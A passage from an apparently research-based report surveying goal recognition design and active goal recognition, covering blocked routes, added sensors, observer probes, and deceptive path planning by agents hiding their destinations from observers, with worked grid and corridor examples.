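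The designer therefore has to estimate an agent's budget, the number of extra moves it would make to deceive. Keren and colleagues prove that a larger budget never lowers the worst-case distinctiveness, so a designer who assumes too small a budget may underestimate how long an agent can hide its goal. Blocks can still make agents with budgets reveal their goals sooner. With up to four blocks and four extra moves (two of each in logistics), the search lowered the worst-case distinctiveness in 35% to 87% of problems, depending on the kind of problem.

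### Careless agents are not deceivers

A budget covers both careless agents and deceivers, but the same barrier can work well against one and fail against the other. Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, design environments for boundedly rational agents, which may behave inefficiently because their resources are limited. Actions in their setting can also have random outcomes.

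Suppose that agents on the small grid choose each move with a probability that falls exponentially with the extra distance it adds, as in the quantal response model with λ = 1. Without the barrier, a right-bound agent first moves up 47% of the time, right 47% and left 6%. With the barrier, it first moves right 88% of the time and left 12%. The barrier makes the first move good evidence of the goal, although these agents can waste two moves and their worst-case figure doesn't improve.

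A designer with records of real journeys could estimate λ, or fit a more detailed model of people's mistakes, and choose the blocks that work best on average. The average would be a misleading guide to how well the blocks work against deceivers, who can choose the unlikely move every time.

### When the observer misses some actions

An agent can also hide its goal by acting where the observer can't see. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, give an example with a truck that delivers parcels between three places. If the observer sees everything, the worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of actions the driver can take without revealing the goal, is 1. The second action reveals which of two sets of deliveries the driver is making. If a roof hides all loading and unloading, the observer sees only the truck's trips, and the driver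 can complete one set of deliveries, eight actions in all, without revealing which set it is. Adding a single sensor that shows when one particular parcel is loaded brings the worst-case distinctiveness back to 1.

The definition now compares what the observer sees. A path is non-distinctive if some path to another goal would produce the same observations, but the measure counts all of the agent's actions, including those the observer doesn't see. This makes the measure asymmetrical between goals. In the truck example, the other set of deliveries can stay hidden for only five actions.

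Adding sensors and blocking actions can work together. In one kind of grid problem with 10% of actions hidden, the average worst-case distinctiveness was 3.67. Allowing the designer four new sensors lowered it to 2.93, four blocked actions to 1.87, and the best mix of up to four changes to 1.75. Sensors don't make anyone's journey longer, but they can't remove ambiguity that would exist even if the observer saw everything.

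In *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016) plan for an agent that wants to keep its goal private. Each action produces one of several possible sensor readings, or none, and different actions can produce the same reading. The planner looks for the legal plan to the agent's real goal that could stay ambiguous for the longest possible time. The agent can't control the readings, so the plan may reveal the goal sooner. For the observer, that longest possible time is an upper limit on how long any legal plan can hide the goal.

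They also prove that making sensors more precise never raises the worst-case distinctiveness. In their logistics problems, this measure depended heavily on the kind of detail the observer received. It averaged 1.2 when the observer could tell which truck, aircraft or parcel an action involved, but not what had happened to it. It averaged 13 when the observer could tell only the type of action, such as that some truck had driven somewhere. An agent may also be able to gain privacy by switching off its phone's GPS, though its navigation would be worse.

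### Why a low worst case can mislead a defender

Ang and colleagues argue that worst-case distinctiveness is unsuitable for security games because it doesn't reflect how strategic agents behave. A strategic attacker takes a detour whenever confusing the defender helps it more than the detour hurts it, rather than keeping its detours within a fixed limit. Whether a detour is worthwhile therefore depends on how the defender will respond.

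The Bayesian game of Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues shows what can go wrong on the small grid. After each move, the defender puts one unit of resources on one of the goals, and the attacker wants its real goal to have as few units as possible when it arrives. The table compares two ways of blocking a single move when the goals are equally likely.

| Blocked move | Worst-case distinctiveness (no detours) | Defender's equilibrium payoff |
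|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| Up from the start | 0 | 5.5 |
| Right from the middle of the top row | 3 | 5.5 |

If all attackers took shortest paths, the barrier above the start would make their first move reveal the goal, and the defender would put all 7 units on the real goal. But both types of attacker can move one square right and then go up to the top row together. The defender learns nothing about the goal in those five moves and puts an average of 2.5 units on the real one. After that, right-bound attackers need two more moves and left-bound ones need four, so the defender adds an average of 3 units, for an average total of 5.5.

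The other block leaves three ambiguous moves, so a designer who followed the worst-case measure would reject it. But the defender does just as well with it. Both types of attacker go up the middle for three moves and then separate with four moves left, so the defender again gets 1.5 + 4 = 5.5.

Worst-case distinctiveness also ignores how likely or important each goal is. The designer may therefore use all the available blocks to separate two harmless goals while a dangerous one stays ambiguous for nearly as long. *Goal Identification Control Using an Information Entropy-Based Goal Uncertainty Metric* (Xu and Yin, 2019) reports that researchers have proposed an expected-case measure, which weights goals by their prior probabilities. But a strategic attacker's choice of path also depends on the defender's response.

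### Choosing blocks by the value of the game

Ang and colleagues let the defender block up to K roads before playing the recognition game described earlier, in which the defender chooses a target to protect at every step. The best blocks give the defender the highest equilibrium payoff. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical as K grows. A 6 × 6 grid has 120 one-way moves between neighbouring squares, so there are 7,140 ways to block two and 280,840 ways to block three.

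They instead add the choice of blocks to the linear program for the game. With V for the defender's expected payoff and f for the probability of protecting a target, as before, the constraint for every road from s to a neighbouring location j becomes

V(G, s) ≤ d + b · f(G, s) + V(G, j) + M · z(s, j)

Here z(s, j) is 1 if the defender blocks the road and 0 if it doesn't, and the defender can block at most K roads. The number M is a penalty for using a blocked road. If M is very large, no attacker will use the road, while a smaller M only discourages attackers from using it. Because each z has to be 0 or 1, this is a mixed-integer program, and the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the size of the map and K.

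The researchers also offer a faster, approximate method. Solving the original linear program gives the probability that an attacker will use each road. If the defender added a tiny toll to a road and nobody changed their behaviour, the defender's payoff would rise by the toll times this probability. The method therefore blocks the busiest road, solves the game again, and repeats until it has placed K blocks. Choosing the K busiest roads at once gave consistently worse results, because attackers' routes change after the first block.

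In one example with two equally likely targets and three blocks, the defender's payoff rose from 30.0 to 40.0 with the approximate method and to 43.3 with the exact one. Ang and colleagues also averaged results over 1,000 random grids for each setting and found that the two methods gave similar payoffs. The exact method's running time grew exponentially with the number of targets, while the approximate method's grew much more slowly. Both were much slower on larger grids, and with more blocks the approximate method took longer than the exact one.

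These payoffs don't directly measure recognition. In the experiments, an attacker lost 10 points for crossing a block, and the defender gained them because the game is zero-sum. A rise in the defender's payoff from 30 to 40 is therefore what would happen if every attacker crossed one block and nothing else changed. Blocks that force attackers to take longer routes also help the defender by giving it more chances to guess correctly. A defender may want all of these benefits, but one who mainly wants an early warning would have to give early recognition more weight in the payoffs. The experiments also don't include blocks chosen to minimise worst-case distinctiveness, so they don't show how much worse a defender would do in practice by using that older measure.

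### When both sides try to control uncertainty

Xu and Yin use network interdiction, in which one side obstructs roads to delay an opponent seeking the shortest route. The observer has a limited supply of obstacles, each of which adds a delay to a road without closing it. The evader sees the obstacles before choosing a route.

They give each road an uncertainty score u, based on the entropy of the goal probabilities after an agent takes it. Entropy is 0 when the observer is certain of the goal and highest when all goals are equally probable. (The published formula averages the entropy of the *other* roads an agent could take, but the worked example scores each road by its own entropy.) The evader treats ambiguous roads as shorter than they are, and the observer treats a delay on an ambiguous road as more valuable. Two weights control the strength of these effects. With both weights at 1,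 as in the tests, the evader's cost for a road of length c is

c / (1 + u) + delay

Suppose an evader can take either of two roads of length 1, a revealing one with u = 0 or an ambiguous one with u = 0.5. Their costs to the evader are 1 and 0.67, so it takes the ambiguous road. If the observer adds a delay of 1 to that road, its cost rises to 1.67 and the evader takes the revealing one. The observer solves a mixed-integer program to choose the obstacles that maximise the cost of the evader's best route.

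In tests on part of the Chicago road network, with 51 junctions and 113 roads, the observer was better at delaying evaders than at exposing them. On average, evaders incurred between 56% and 91% of the total delay the observer had placed on the network. The effect on how early the recogniser became at least 80% sure of the real goal was smaller, averaging between 1.9% and 19.7% of the path length. The choice of weights may be one reason. When both are 1, the observer's extra reward for obstructing ambiguous roads cancels out, so a delay counts equally on every road.

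The model is also less strategic than it first appears. The uncertainty scores come from a recogniser that starts from equal probabilities at every junction and ignores both the route so far and the evader's wish to hide. The program is written for one destination, and the results are reported separately for each possible real goal, so the observer seems to place its obstacles using knowledge of the goal it is supposed to infer. By contrast, the defender in Ang and colleagues' game has to choose one set of blocks for all possible targets.

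### The cost to honest users

Keren and colleagues' original rule, that the shortest path to any goal must not get longer, was meant to protect the comfort of ordinary users, but it does so only partly. On the small grid, the barrier above the start removes 20 of the 35 shortest paths to each corner, which could cause crowding on the rest. The rule also covers only the goals on the designer's list. A traveller going to, say, a shop in the middle of the top row now needs six moves instead of four.

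Xu and Yin drop the rule because they consider a limit on the observer's resources more relevant in adversarial settings. Ang and colleagues' game also lacks such a rule, and it includes no honest travellers. In a public place, leaving out the rule could lead to a very poor design. If one traveller in a thousand is an attacker, a block that adds one move to every journey makes honest travellers take 999 extra moves for each attacker it affects. A designer could limit how much longer each honest journey may become, or subtract the expected delay from the defender's payoff.

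A layout that reveals an attacker's destination early also reveals everyone else's, so honest travellers lose privacy. The destination of an honest person who takes the shortest path is easier to infer than that of a deceiver who accepts a detour. On the small grid, the barrier above the start exposes every honest traveller's destination after one move but raises the defender's payoff against strategic attackers by only a tenth.

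## What can an observer gain by acting to expose the goal?

The designer in the last section made every change before anyone arrived, but an observer can also act while the agent is on its way. For example, a guard can walk over for a better view, send up a drone, or shut a door to see which way a visitor turns. In active goal recognition, the observer chooses actions that help it tell the remaining candidate goals apart. Each action has a downside, such as taking time, using money or keeping the observer from other work.

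### When to look

In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) study an observer that has its own job to do. In one of their test problems, a person starts in the middle of a corridor with 21 doors, walks to one of them and waits for the observer to open it remotely. At each step, the observer can work for a reward of 10, check where the person is for a penalty of 2, or open a door. It gains 100 for opening the right door once the person is there and loses 100 for any other attempt to open a door.

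They treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of planning when some facts are hidden. The observer keeps a probability for every combination of the person's position and goal, and updates these probabilities after each step. A general-purpose solver computes the best action for each set of probabilities the observer might hold.

In the solution, the observer works for a few steps before it looks. If the person has stopped, it opens the door. Otherwise, it goes back to work and looks again later. An early look isn't worth the penalty, which totals 12 because the observer also misses a step of work. For example, if the person walks past one door per step and is five doors from the middle after five steps, they could want any of the last six doors on that side. After ten steps, a single look always identifies the door.

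This observer scored 205 on average. An observer that could always see the person without giving anything up to do so scored 223, one that only worked scored 157, and one that only tried to identify the door scored 68. The solver failed on versions of the test problems with more than about 6,000 states.

### Where to look

Another paper called *Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) uses contingent plans, which branch according to what the observer finds. In its main example, a terrorist is trying to leave a city by plane, train or bus. The police can set up only one roadblock, so they first have to find out which one the terrorist plans to take, using some fixed cameras and a drone.

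The method relies on landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point on every possible way to reach a goal. If every route to the airport passes the library, being at the library is a landmark for the airport. The observer repeats four steps:

1. List the landmarks of each remaining goal.
2. Pick those that the fewest goals share.
3. Use a planner to find a way of checking one of them, such as flying the drone to the library.
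4. Carry out the plan and give the result to an ordinary goal recogniser, which removes goals that no longer fit.

Shvo and McIlraith tested this on 15 problems in each of seven settings. They measured how much of the agent's behaviour was still to come when the recogniser settled on the real goal. The active observer recognised the goal earlier than the passive one in every setting. In the terrorist problem, 90.3% of the behaviour was still to come for the active observer, compared with 84.8% for the passive one. The gap was largest in a warehouse problem, at 65.9% compared with 44.1%.

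The comparison favours the active observer. It received the same observations as the passive one plus the results of its tests, and the researchers didn't count the time needed to plan and run them. The simulation also drew a test result at random whenever the landmark belonged to the real goal. As they describe the procedure, a test could therefore show the agent at a place it hadn't reached yet.

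Another experiment showed why the observer's actions need limits. When the observer could steal keys, shut down servers or break vehicles, the planner often ruled out goals by making them impossible. The researchers normally prevented this by removing any action that could affect a landmark.

An observer can also learn from not seeing the agent. Suppose 90% of agents heading for goal A pass a camera, but only 10% of those heading for goal B do. If the goals are equally likely at first and the camera has detected nobody by the time an agent would have passed, the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A camera on a road that leads to both goals would almost certainly detect the agent but reveal little about its goal.

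*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of evidence in an observer that moves around a grid with a limited field of view. The observer keeps joint probabilities for the agent's position and goal, so an empty view changes both. In tests with three candidate goals, one version simply moved towards the agent's most likely position. By the end of the journey, it gave the real goal a probability above one half in 60% to 82% of cases, depending on the grid size and how far away the agent started. An observer that searched for the agent and followed it, but learned nothing from empty views, reached that level in 16% to 66% of cases. The inference method that used empty views still did better when both methods received identical observations.

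They also tried planning ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which converged on the real goal earlier than the simple rule when the agent started nearby, but later when it started further away. On large grids, the search reached only about four steps ahead on average, often too few to include a sighting.

### Closing a route in time

In *Active Goal Recognition Design*, Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021) let the observer change the map during the journey. They describe a toddler running towards both a sandpit and a slide that is too dangerous for her. A designer could have built a wall between the two, but without one, her carer can step into her path so that she has to go left or right, which reveals her goal.

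In the model, the observer and the agent take turns and see each other's moves. The agent always takes a shortest path, and the observer may not lengthen the shortest path to any goal. The program searches a tree of possible futures, picking the best intervention at the observer's turns and averaging over the possible moves at the agent's turns. It assumes that all shortest paths to a goal are equally likely. After each real move, it updates the goal probabilities by Bayes' rule and searches again.

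The observer tries to minimise the expected share of the journey that the agent has completed when its goal becomes clear. Gall and colleagues prefer this to counting ambiguous steps because it gives priority to goals the agent is about to reach. In one example, goal A is three moves away and goal C is four. Half the agents bound for each goal reveal it after one move and half after three, so the average share is 2/3 for A and 1/2 for C. The observer can close either ambiguous route and save the same number of ambiguous steps, but closing the one to A lowers A's share by 1/3, while closing the one to C lowers C's by only 1/4. The observer should close the route to A first, because otherwise half the agents bound for A will reveal their goal only on arrival.

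Timing also affects which routes are worth closing. In another example, the best square to block is directly in front of the agent, but the observer can't get there before the agent does, so it should go to a square further up the corridor. Gall and colleagues point out that Shvo and McIlraith's method doesn't account for such deadlines.

The search finds the best intervention, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. The experiments went up to five moves and measured running time, not how much earlier the observer recognised the goal.

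### What a probe is worth

Suppose an intruder enters a building and heads for one of two equally likely targets, the left room or the right room. A left corridor leads to the left room, a right corridor leads to the right room, and a central corridor leads to a lobby between the rooms. All the routes are equally long. A guard sees which corridor the intruder enters and then chooses one room to protect. The guard gains 1 point for protecting the intruder's target. Before the intruder chooses a corridor, the guard can close the central one, but loses 0.15 points for doing so because it delays other people.

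An intruder who isn't aware of the guard uses the central corridor half the time. If the corridor is open, the guard learns which room is the target only half the time. He gains 0.5 bits on average, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. If he closes it, he always learns the target and gains the full bit. The probe therefore adds 0.5 bits and raises his chance of protecting the right room from 0.75 to 1. This increase of 0.25 is enough to justify the probe.

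The same probe can be a waste of money when the guard already has a good idea of the goal.

| Probability of the left room | Information added by the probe | Success without the probe | Success with the probe | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 bits | 0.75 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 bits | 0.95 | 1 | −0.10 |

In the second row, the probe still adds information, but that information would rarely change which room the guard protects.

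### When the agent expects to be probed

These calculations assume that the intruder ignores the guard, and the active methods described so far make similar assumptions. Amato and Baisero's targets follow fixed rules, and Shvo and McIlraith's agents take optimal paths. Zhang and colleagues state that their agent is unaware of the observer and unaffected by it. The agent in Gall and colleagues' model finds another shortest path when the observer blocks its way, but it doesn't anticipate blocks.

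An intruder who knows about the guard always takes the central corridor if it is open, so the guard learns nothing and is right half the time. If the guard closes it, the intruder can feint by entering the wrong side corridor and crossing over later. Suppose feinting lowers the intruder's payoff by 0.2. This is then the feint game from earlier in this report. In equilibrium, the intruder feints half the time, so the guard learns nothing from which corridor he enters and is still right only half the time.

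The intruder's expected loss rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but only because he now incurs an average penalty of 0.1 from feinting. In a zero-sum game, the probe is therefore worth 0.1 to the guard, less than the guard spends on it. More generally, the probe is worth half the penalty for a feint, until that penalty equals the intruder's loss when the guard guesses correctly. Above that point, the intruder does better not to feint, and the probe exposes the goal every time. A probe can expose an unaware agent just by separating the *shortest* paths to two goals, but to expose a deceiver it must also impose a large penalty for starting down the wrong path.

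A guard who cares only about protecting the right room gains nothing from the probe in this equilibrium. He can do better by closing the corridor and committing to trust the intruder's heading 59% of the time. As in the earlier commitment example, the intruder then goes directly and the guard is right 59% of the time. Commitment alone wouldn't help, because the intruder would take the central corridor.

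Deception can also stop an observer from checking its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues' observer receives a reward equal to the sum of the squares of its goal probabilities. If the probabilities are correct, this is the average probability it gives to the real goal. But the reward is just as high when the observer is certain of a decoy as when it is certain of the real goal. With two possible goals, an undecided observer scores 0.5, while one that is 95% sure of the wrong goal scores 0.905 and so has little incentive to check.

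A visible probe also tells the agent that someone is watching, so Shvo and McIlraith suggest that an observer may need to hide its actions. Sometimes, though, the observer probes to get a reaction. Gall and colleagues cite earlier work by Froduald Kabanza, Francis Bisson and others on provoking opponents into revealing their intentions. To use this method, the observer must know how an opponent with each intention would react, and a deceiver can fake a reaction as well as a route.

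### Deceiving an observer who can intervene

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) takes the agent's point of view. The agent crosses a network of roads towards a hidden goal, and the observer can interfere once, choosing from a list of interventions that the agent also knows. An intervention can remove places or roads or change the cost of using them, but it can't remove the start or the goals. The observer intervenes to make the agent's journey as costly as possible, not to learn the goal, but its choice depends on what it believes the goal to be.

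The observer forms its beliefs much like the naive observers in earlier sections. It compares the cost of reaching each goal from the agent's current location with the cost from the start, and makes some allowance for inefficient behaviour. The observer then picks the intervention i with the highest value of

the sum over all goals G of b(G) · J(i, G)

where b(G) is its belief in G, and J(i, G) is the cost of travelling from the start to G after intervention i.

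Suppose there are two goals, each normally at a distance of 10, and the observer can block one of two roads. The table shows the resulting distances.

| | Agent bound for left goal | Agent bound for right goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Block left road** | 16 | 10 |
| **Block right road** | 10 | 14 |

If the observer assigns probability b to the right-hand goal, it expects the agent's cost to be 16 − 6b when it blocks the left road and 10 + 4b when it blocks the right one. These are equal when b is 0.6. A right-bound agent therefore only has to keep b below 0.6 for the observer to block the wrong road. It doesn't have to convince the observer that it is going left, and any further deception would waste effort.

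Suttle and colleagues turn this idea into two measures for the agent to minimise:

- The *agent value of belief* is what the agent will really have to pay after the intervention the observer would choose. For a right-bound agent, it is 10 if b is below 0.6 and 14 if b is above 0.6. Minimising it resembles exaggeration, because the agent steers the observer towards a harmless choice.
- The *observer value of belief* is the cost the observer expects its best intervention to impose. It is the larger of 16 − 6b and 10 + 4b, and is lowest, at 12.4, when b is 0.6. Minimising it resembles ambiguity, because the observer's information is then least useful for choosing a road.

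The second measure ignores which goal is real. At b = 0.6 the observer could still block the road that the agent needs.

The planner finds the path to the agent's real goal with the lowest total of one of the two measures, summed over all the places the agent visits. It does this by solving a linear program whose unknowns are the expected number of times the agent makes each move. A second linear program picks the shortest path among equally good solutions.

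A discount factor between 0 and 1 controls how long a detour the agent will take to deceive. The planner multiplies the measure at each place by this factor once for each step from the start. If the factor is close to 1, every extra step adds to the total, so the agent takes an almost direct path. If it is small, places far from the start add little to the total, so the paths become longer and more deceptive.

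### How well it worked

Suttle and colleagues compared their two planners with three others on two grid maps, where the observer could place an obstacle on one of a few marked squares. Two of the others were existing planners for exaggeration and ambiguity, which assume the observer only watches. The third, a conservative planner, minimises the agent's worst-case cost and ignores what the observer believes.

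The existing planners often deceived to no purpose. On the second map, the observer's obstacles could affect journeys to only two of the goals. The exaggerating planner also made detours to confuse the observer about the other goals, although this couldn't change where the observer put the obstacle. The ambiguous planner did the same at one setting of the discount factor. On the first map, the new planners feinted towards the right-hand obstacle site to draw the obstacle there, which would leave the shortest path to the real goal open.

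The researchers then varied when the observer intervened. Each agent followed its planned path until the obstacle appeared, then took the shortest remaining route. The researchers compared the total length of each journey with the shortest path on the original map, averaging over ten settings of the discount factor.

The new planners did best in what Suttle and colleagues call the critical deception window, when the observer's belief is sensitive to the agent's movements and an obstacle can still cause a long delay. On the first map, where this window ran from step 1 to step 5, the new planners beat both existing ones and did at least about as well as the conservative planner. On the second map, where it ran from step 19 to step 30, they again clearly beat the exaggerating planner, but the ambiguous one overtook them after step 26. Outside the window, results depended on the map, and the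 existing planners did better on the first.

The test used only two maps, and an agent that doesn't know when the observer will act can't choose a planner to suit the window. The observer is also weaker than it needs to be, because it calculates the effect of each obstacle as if the agent were still at the start. It may therefore block a square that the agent has already passed.

Suttle and colleagues acknowledge that their observer is naive. An observer that expected deception could do better by ignoring the agent's path and choosing at random. In the two-road example, blocking the left road 40% of the time and the right road 60% of the time gives the agent an average cost of 12.4, whichever goal is real. Against the naive observer, a successful deceiver's cost is only 10, plus that of any detour it makes to mislead.

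### Does anyone solve the game for both sides?

None of these five methods finds an equilibrium between an observer who probes and an agent who expects it. In the first four, only the observer takes the other side's behaviour into account when planning, and in Suttle and colleagues' method, only the agent does. Their conservative planner solves a game, but it prepares for the most harmful intervention whatever the observer believes, so deception has no role. They chose a naive observer partly because it makes the problem easy to solve. They list several games with active observers in which researchers have characterised equilibria, but say computing the strategies is still difficult.

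The Bayesian game of Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues has an equilibrium in which both sides act during the journey. But the defender never acts to learn, because its resources don't block the attacker or give the defender a better view. Adding probes would make the defender's choices harder, because an action that gains nothing now could still be worth taking for what it reveals later. The attacker would also have to decide how to behave before a probe, how to react to it, and what to infer if none comes. The corridor example avoids most of these complications because the guard has only one probe and must use it before the intruder moves.
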